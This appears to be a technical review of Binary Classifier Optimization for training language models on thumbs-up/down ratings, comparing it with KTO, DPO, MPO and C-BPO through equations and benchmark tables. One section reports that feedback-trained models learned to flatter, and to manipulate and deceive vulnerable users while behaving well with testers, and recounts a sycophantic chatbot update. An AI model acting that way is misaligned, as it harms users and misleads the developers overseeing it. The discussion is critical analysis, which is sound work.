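The current documentation no longer describes how the trainer computes δ. If the trainer still averages all rewards together, as it did in 2024, unbalanced ratings also change how strongly training pushes on each kind of response. Suppose a quarter of the ratings are thumbs-ups with an average reward of 0, and the rest are thumbs-downs with an average reward of −2. Averaging all rewards together gives δ = −1.5, while the paper's formula gives δ = −1. At those average rewards, training with the paper's δ pushes on both kinds of response with equal force, 0.27. With δ = −1.5, the force is 0.18 on a thumbs-up response and 0.38 on a thumbs-down response, even though the data already contain three times as many thumbs-downs.

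BCOTrainer is in the library's experimental section. Hugging Face warns on its *Experimental* page that any release may change or remove anything in that section, and tells developers not to rely on it in production. KTO has a more secure place because, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, users import its trainer from the main library.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Even with perfect weights, the ratings themselves would be a problem, because people sometimes approve of responses that are bad for them. Suppose that a chatbot answers the same question honestly half the time and with flattery the other half, and that users approve of 70% of the honest answers and 90% of the flattering ones. The target logits with UDM are then −0.54 for honesty and 0.81 for flattery, so the classifier still trains the model to flatter even though UDM has removed every difference between prompts.

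In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to earn positive ratings through manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the problem. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the experiments are better evidence that this failure is possible than of how common it would be.

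OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update after users complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic. OpenAI explained in *expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from ChatGPT, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they may have caused the sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

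Before release, OpenAI tested the new model on a small number of users, using measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test. According to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's own testers had found the model slightly "off", but the positive ratings from users persuaded the company to release it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

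OpenAI used the clicks as one reward signal among several, which is how reinforcement learning usually combines different goals. It did not isolate the effect of the ratings or describe using BCO. In BCO, the model learns only from the ratings, so there is no other signal for them to weaken, and only the comparison with the reference model limits how far the model changes. A developer using BCO would therefore have to deal with flattery before training, by filtering the ratings or adding examples from other sources.

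One way to look for trouble in advance comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sorts conversations by their potential for disempowerment, the risk that users lose control over their own beliefs or decisions. It then compares the share of thumbs-ups in the risky conversations with the share overall, which any developer with a log of ratings can also do. The study also finds that in high-risk domains, the rate of risky conversations tended to be higher in months when the domain was more popular. That correlation can't establish that users prefer them, because other differences between domains could produce the same pattern.

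## 2024 to 2026: the revised paper, the comparison with KTO and tests by other groups

The first large use of BCO came from outside Kakao and involved no user ratings. In November 2024 the developers of InternVL, a family of open models that take images as well as text, wanted to improve their models' reasoning. They found that models trained with DPO on a large set of pairs might repeat themselves or fail to give sensible explanations. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore combined DPO with two other losses and called the mixture Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO).

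### Mixed Preference Optimization

For each pair of responses, MPO minimises a weighted sum of

- the DPO loss, which compares the two responses;
- the BCO loss with a reward shift, which labels the chosen response good and the rejected one bad;
- the SFT loss, −log π_θ(y_w|x) divided by the length of the chosen response.

About 2.5 million of the full dataset's roughly 3 million pairs concern questions with known answers. InternVL2 models generated up to 32 solutions to each question, and the developers paired correct solutions with wrong ones. These pairs suit a classifier well because "good" means "correct" for every prompt. For the remaining pairs, the model completed the second half of a response without seeing the image, and this completion became the rejected response.

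Before settling on the mixture, Wang and colleagues compared ten preference methods on M3CoT, a set of reasoning questions about images. They trained InternVL2-8B on M3CoT's training questions, then tested it both answering directly and writing out its reasoning first. The table gives the accuracy of the main methods in per cent.

| Training | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 |
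| SFT | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| DPO + SFT | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| BCO + SFT | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| DPO + BCO + SFT (MPO) | 77.7 | 79.1 |

BCO had the best score of the ten methods in both columns. The DPO model did worse when it wrote out its reasoning, but adding the SFT loss fixed this and raised its score by 6.2 points. Adding the same loss did not improve BCO's score. This slightly weakens the concern that the reward shift leaves BCO with DPO's likelihood displacement, though accuracy is only indirect evidence.

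BCO's contribution to the final mixture looks small. Adding it to DPO and SFT raised scores by 1.3 points on direct answers and 0.2 points with written reasoning, and Wang and colleagues show no error bars for these scores. They also trained every method at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for DPO on models of this size. The higher rate may explain some of DPO's trouble. KTO was not among the ten methods they tested.

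Later InternVL models kept the recipe. In December 2024 InternVL (2024) released seven InternVL2.5 models with 1 to 78 billion parameters, all trained with the same three losses. Their average score over eight benchmarks rose by 1.3 to 2.5 points. All seven improved on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, but six got slightly worse on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects. InternVL's *Mixed Preference Optimization*, the official training guide for the next generation, InternVL3, again covers seven models with up to 78 billion parameters, and training uses only about 400,000 of the 3 million pairs. These results show that the mixture works at scale, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from BCO.

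### How each method treats extreme examples

Jung and colleagues presented the revised BCO paper in Vienna in July 2025. It keeps the bound and the reward shift but drops UDM and the experiments on mismatched prompts. It adds newer models, a new dataset and a more detailed case against KTO.

Part of that case concerns how strongly each loss weights an example. For a thumbs-up response with implicit reward r, and with BCO's δ and KTO's z_ref both set to zero, BCO raises the response's log-probability in proportion to σ(−r), and KTO in proportion to σ(r)σ(−r).

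| Reward r of a thumbs-up response | BCO: σ(−r) | KTO: σ(r)σ(−r) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

BCO and KTO have similar gradients for thumbs-up responses that already have high rewards, but BCO's gradient is much larger when the model has made the response less probable. At r = −4, it is about 56 times as large as KTO's. With β = 0.1, a 200-token response reaches that reward if each token becomes 18% less probable, so such a low reward is plausible. For thumbs-down responses the pattern is reversed, and KTO's gradient is close to zero when the reward is very high.

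Jung and colleagues see this as a flaw because the model learns least from the examples it gets most wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues value it as protection against mislabelled examples, and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data if the model learns too little from hard but correctly labelled examples.

The difference is clearest when many people rate the same response. Suppose a share q of them approve. BCO's upward and downward pushes balance when σ(r) = q, so the reward settles at log[q/(1 − q)], which is 2.2 for 90% approval and 0.41 for 60%. KTO's net push is (2q − 1)σ(r)σ(−r), which is upward at every value of r whenever q is above one half. KTO therefore keeps moving the reward towards the majority's view, however small the majority. This is better if the dissenting ratings are mistakes, but if they reflect real doubts about the response, KTO discards information that BCO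 keeps. Jung and colleagues did not test either method on deliberately mislabelled data.

### The dispute over the reference point

The two groups also disagree about where to put the boundary between good and bad responses. KTO clips its reference point at zero because it estimates the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, which is never negative.

Jung and colleagues point instead to the average over the reference model's responses, which is never positive. This average falls as soon as the policy changes, and after SFT on the chosen responses, the rewards of the training examples tend to fall too. Both groups are right about their own average, but the classifier has to sort the training examples, so the average over those examples is a more useful guide to where the boundary should be.

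For the earlier pair with rewards of −1 and −3, clipping holds z_ref at zero, so KTO raises the chosen response with a force of 0.197 but lowers the rejected one with a force of only 0.045. Without clipping, z_ref could move to −2, and both forces would be 0.197. Jung and colleagues conclude that clipping anchors the average reward at zero and keeps the policy too close to the reference model. Clipping only tends to have this effect, because KTO's loss also falls when thumbs-up rewards stay near zero and thumbs-down rewards drop far below zero.

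To check the argument, Jung and colleagues tracked Llama-3.1-8B during training on Capybara, a set of paired conversations. KTO's z_ref fell to zero early on. Models trained with BCO and DPO drifted about equally far from the reference model, while those trained with KTO and plain BCE levelled off closer to it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted this collapse. They write that the estimate will quickly approach zero if SFT has already used the thumbs-up responses, and that developers can then set it to zero to save computation. The Capybara experiment therefore tested KTO in the situation where its reference point has the least effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary without such SFT. In one of their tests, removing the reference point lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard.

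The drift measurements are also weaker evidence than they look. Jung and colleagues estimated the divergence from the average log-ratio of the training responses, which is almost the same quantity as δ, so the measurement mostly confirms that average rewards fall further under BCO and DPO. They also trained all methods at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and find that its best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. KTO may therefore have stayed close to its reference model partly because it was trained too slowly.

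### Results on pairs and on HelpSteer2

The 2025 experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds. On paired data from UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO and plain BCE beat SFT but usually trailed DPO. BCO performed about as well as DPO. Its small leads for the two larger models on UltraFeedback were not statistically significant.

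Response length may explain some of BCO's lead over KTO. On Capybara, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 417 tokens per response after BCO, 387 after DPO and 323 after KTO. BCO produced the longest responses in all four combinations of model and dataset that Jung and colleagues measured, and they note that length roughly correlated with performance. They told the judge to ignore length, but such an instruction may not fully work.

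HelpSteer2 is closer to real ratings. Most of its prompts come from ChatGPT conversations that people shared online, and each prompt has two responses with helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. Jung and colleagues dropped pairs with equal scores, which left 7,221 pairs for DPO. For BCO and KTO, they split these pairs into 14,442 single ratings, counting a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. This made 38.65% of them positive. For BCO, they then sampled thumbs-up examples more often to balance the two halves of its loss.

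BCO beat DPO and KTO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones. BCO may have beaten DPO because the ratings include an absolute standard. DPO treats a response with a score of 2 as preferred if the other response scored 1, whereas BCO treats both as bad.

The data were still much tidier than a log of clicks. Because Jung and colleagues removed ties, no prompt can have two thumbs-ups. The 38.65% thumbs-up share therefore means that about 5,580 prompts have one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down, and about 1,640 have two thumbs-downs. Every prompt with a thumbs-up also has a thumbs-down, so the experiment barely tests the mismatch that UDM was meant to correct.

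KTO may have been at a disadvantage here too. To balance the labels, the paper gives KTO a weight of λ_U = 1.58, but λ_U applies to thumbs-downs, which were already the majority. Taken literally, this sets λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) to 0.40, far below the range of 1 to 1.5 that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. When they tried a ratio of 0.5 on another model, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. The symbol may just be a misprint, but if it isn't, the HelpSteer2 win rates are weak evidence of how well KTO can perform.

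### Chat benchmarks

Jung and colleagues also used HelpSteer2 to further train two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. MT-Bench uses a model to grade conversations out of 10, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures a win rate adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard measures a win rate against an older GPT-4 on difficult prompts. The comparison includes IPO, a DPO variant designed to reduce overfitting, and NCA, the method by Chen and colleagues that needs several responses per prompt.

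| Model and training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 8.28 | 20.90 | 26.86 |
| Llama, DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 |
| Llama, IPO | 8.19 | 30.31 | 20.39 |
| Llama, KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 |
| Llama, NCA | 8.32 | 25.63 | 29.64 |
| Llama, BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 |
| Qwen, no further training | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| Qwen, DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
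| Qwen, IPO | 8.48 | 32.97 | 50.18 |
| Qwen, KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| Qwen, NCA | 8.45 | 30.24 | 48.98 |
| Qwen, BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

BCO beat KTO in all six comparisons. The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about two points either way. If these are 95% intervals, BCO's 3.6-point lead over KTO on Llama is the only one clearly larger than chance would produce. Its leads over DPO were 1.9 and 2.8 points. Answer length is less likely to explain BCO's lead here, because the untrained Llama model wrote the longest Arena-Hard answers and still scored below BCO.

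BCO's results on Qwen are mixed. On AlpacaEval, the BCO model scored below both the DPO model and Qwen with no further training. The KTO model scored lower still. All methods again used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷.

These tests also leave out GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, the tasks on which KTO had its largest recorded lead over a classifier loss. That earlier result doesn't show that KTO is better than BCO, though. Ethayarajh and colleagues changed only the shape of KTO's loss and kept its clipped reference point, so they tested something closer to plain BCE than to BCO.

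Jung and colleagues say the paper's main limitation is the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary ratings. The HelpSteer2 prompts came from real users, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not.

### C-BPO: other people's writing as negative examples

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) independently compares BCO and KTO on a different problem, teaching a model to write like a particular person. It treats that person's past texts as thumbs-ups and other people's texts as thumbs-downs. DPO can't use the two sets directly because they answer different prompts.

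They tested Mistral-7B on five writing tasks. Every method that trained on a user's texts started from a model already fine-tuned on the task in general. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

| Task | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.357 | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
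| Reviews | 0.289 | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.253 | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

BCO beat KTO on all five tasks, including when scored by ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference text. Some of the leads are tiny, and KTO was again trained at a learning rate (here 10⁻⁶) below the recommended one. BCO scored lower than plain fine-tuning on ROUGE-1 in every task, and for headlines and titles it scored lower than the model it started from.

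Ma and colleagues blame the negative examples, which were titles by other scholars. Those are still good titles, so a model that learns to avoid them also unlearns some of what makes titles good. Both BCO and KTO performed worse when the negatives came from the people most similar to the user.

Their method, C-BPO, makes two repairs. The first treats the other people's texts as a mixture. A share α of them behaves like the user's own writing, and only the rest is truly negative. Let N_others be the average thumbs-down loss on the other people's texts, and N_user the loss that the user's own texts would have if someone labelled them bad. Then N_others = α N_user + (1 − α) N_true, and solving for the loss on the true negatives gives

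N_true = (N_others − α N_user) / (1 − α).

C-BPO adds this estimate to the usual thumbs-up loss and replaces negative estimates with zero, because a flexible model can otherwise drive the estimate below zero and overfit. To estimate α before training, Ma and colleagues train a small classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's and measure how often it mistakes other people's texts for the user's.

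The subtraction also makes C-BPO more like SFT. With s = r_θ − δ, the loss on one of the user's texts becomes −log σ(s) + [α/(1 − α)] log σ(−s), as long as the estimate stays above zero. At α = 0.5 this equals −s, and minimising −s raises the log-probability of the text, as SFT does. For smaller α, the loss is a blend of BCO and SFT. So part of C-BPO's advantage over BCO may come from an SFT term, which also fixed DPO in the InternVL experiments.

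The second repair changes how δ is calculated. Ma and colleagues say that standard BCO averages the rewards of positive and negative examples jointly, so δ drifts towards the rewards of the larger set. They instead keep a separate moving average for each set and use the midpoint. This mostly restores the BCO paper's formula, which gives the two averages equal weight and which TRL's version had changed. The repair mattered most when a user had written little and the negatives outnumbered the positives by 1.5 to 1. In that case, C-BPO with the joint average did worse than plain fine-tuning, and separate averages largely prevented the drop.
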